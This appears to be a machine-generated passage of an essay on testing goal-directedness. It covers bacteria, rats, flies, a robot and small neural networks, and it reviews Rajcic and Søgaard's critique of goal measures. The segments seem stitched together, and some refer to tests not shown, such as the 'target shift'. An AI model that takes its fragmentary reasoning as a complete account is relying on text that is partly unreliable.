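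By the same reasoning, a bacterium and natural selection pass when taken as one system. The populations that Bai and colleagues kept in denser gel evolved shorter runs, although no single cell had to change its rule. The bacterium's success with reversed effects doesn't make it an agent by itself, because it reaches the food without adapting anything. The rat that presses less for a spoiled food does better, because it changes its behavior within its own lifetime when the value of the outcome changes.

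Passing is rather easy if the system includes its designers. The potter shaped the bowl so that the marble would come to rest in the middle, and would have shaped it differently if marbles rolled uphill. So if the thermostat and its designers pass together, the marble and the potter do too. Passing then shows that something within the chosen boundary adapts, and in both examples that is a person.

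Kenton and colleagues accept that what their method classifies as a decision or a goal can change with the variables included in the model. For example, if a model includes the mouse's position but not the cheese, the method will classify being on the right-hand square as the mouse's goal.

### Can any test settle which goal it is?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither a system's behaviour nor its internals can settle which goal it has, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a 2024 measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well the hypothesis that it is pursuing a given goal predicts its actions. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that searches for cheese does no better than one that wanders at random, so the measure can't tell them apart, which is the same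 problem as in Scheffler's case of the missing mouse.

Another question is how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it. All of these goals would lead to the same run. If two mice are watching each other, each one's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

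Examining a system's internals is also difficult, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. Part of the goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that searches only for something yellow may reliably find cheese even though nothing inside it represents cheese.

To test the internal approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

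The experiment can't support that claim, because the classifier had to find a code common to hundreds of separately trained networks, and there may be none. Flies don't share one either, but moving the goal signal within one fly moves its heading. A target shift tests one system at a time, so it works even if each system stores its target differently. It also involves changing the variable and observing the effect, whereas a classifier only detects patterns.

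Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a bigger problem for the target shift. They cite recordings from mice that had learned a multi-step task, in which brain cells tracked the mouse's progress towards the next goal. They take this to mean that a mouse need not represent a goal to reach it. If so, a search for a stored end state could find nothing in an animal that reaches its goals very flexibly.

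These tests also correctly show how specific a goal is. Changing Bug2's coordinates and erasing the cross on the floor show that the robot heads for a place, not a painted mark. The laser shows that a fly is holding a heading, but not what the heading is for. Devaluing the food shows that Adams and Dickinson's rats weren't working for just any food, but finding out whether they were working for its taste or its calories would take another experiment.
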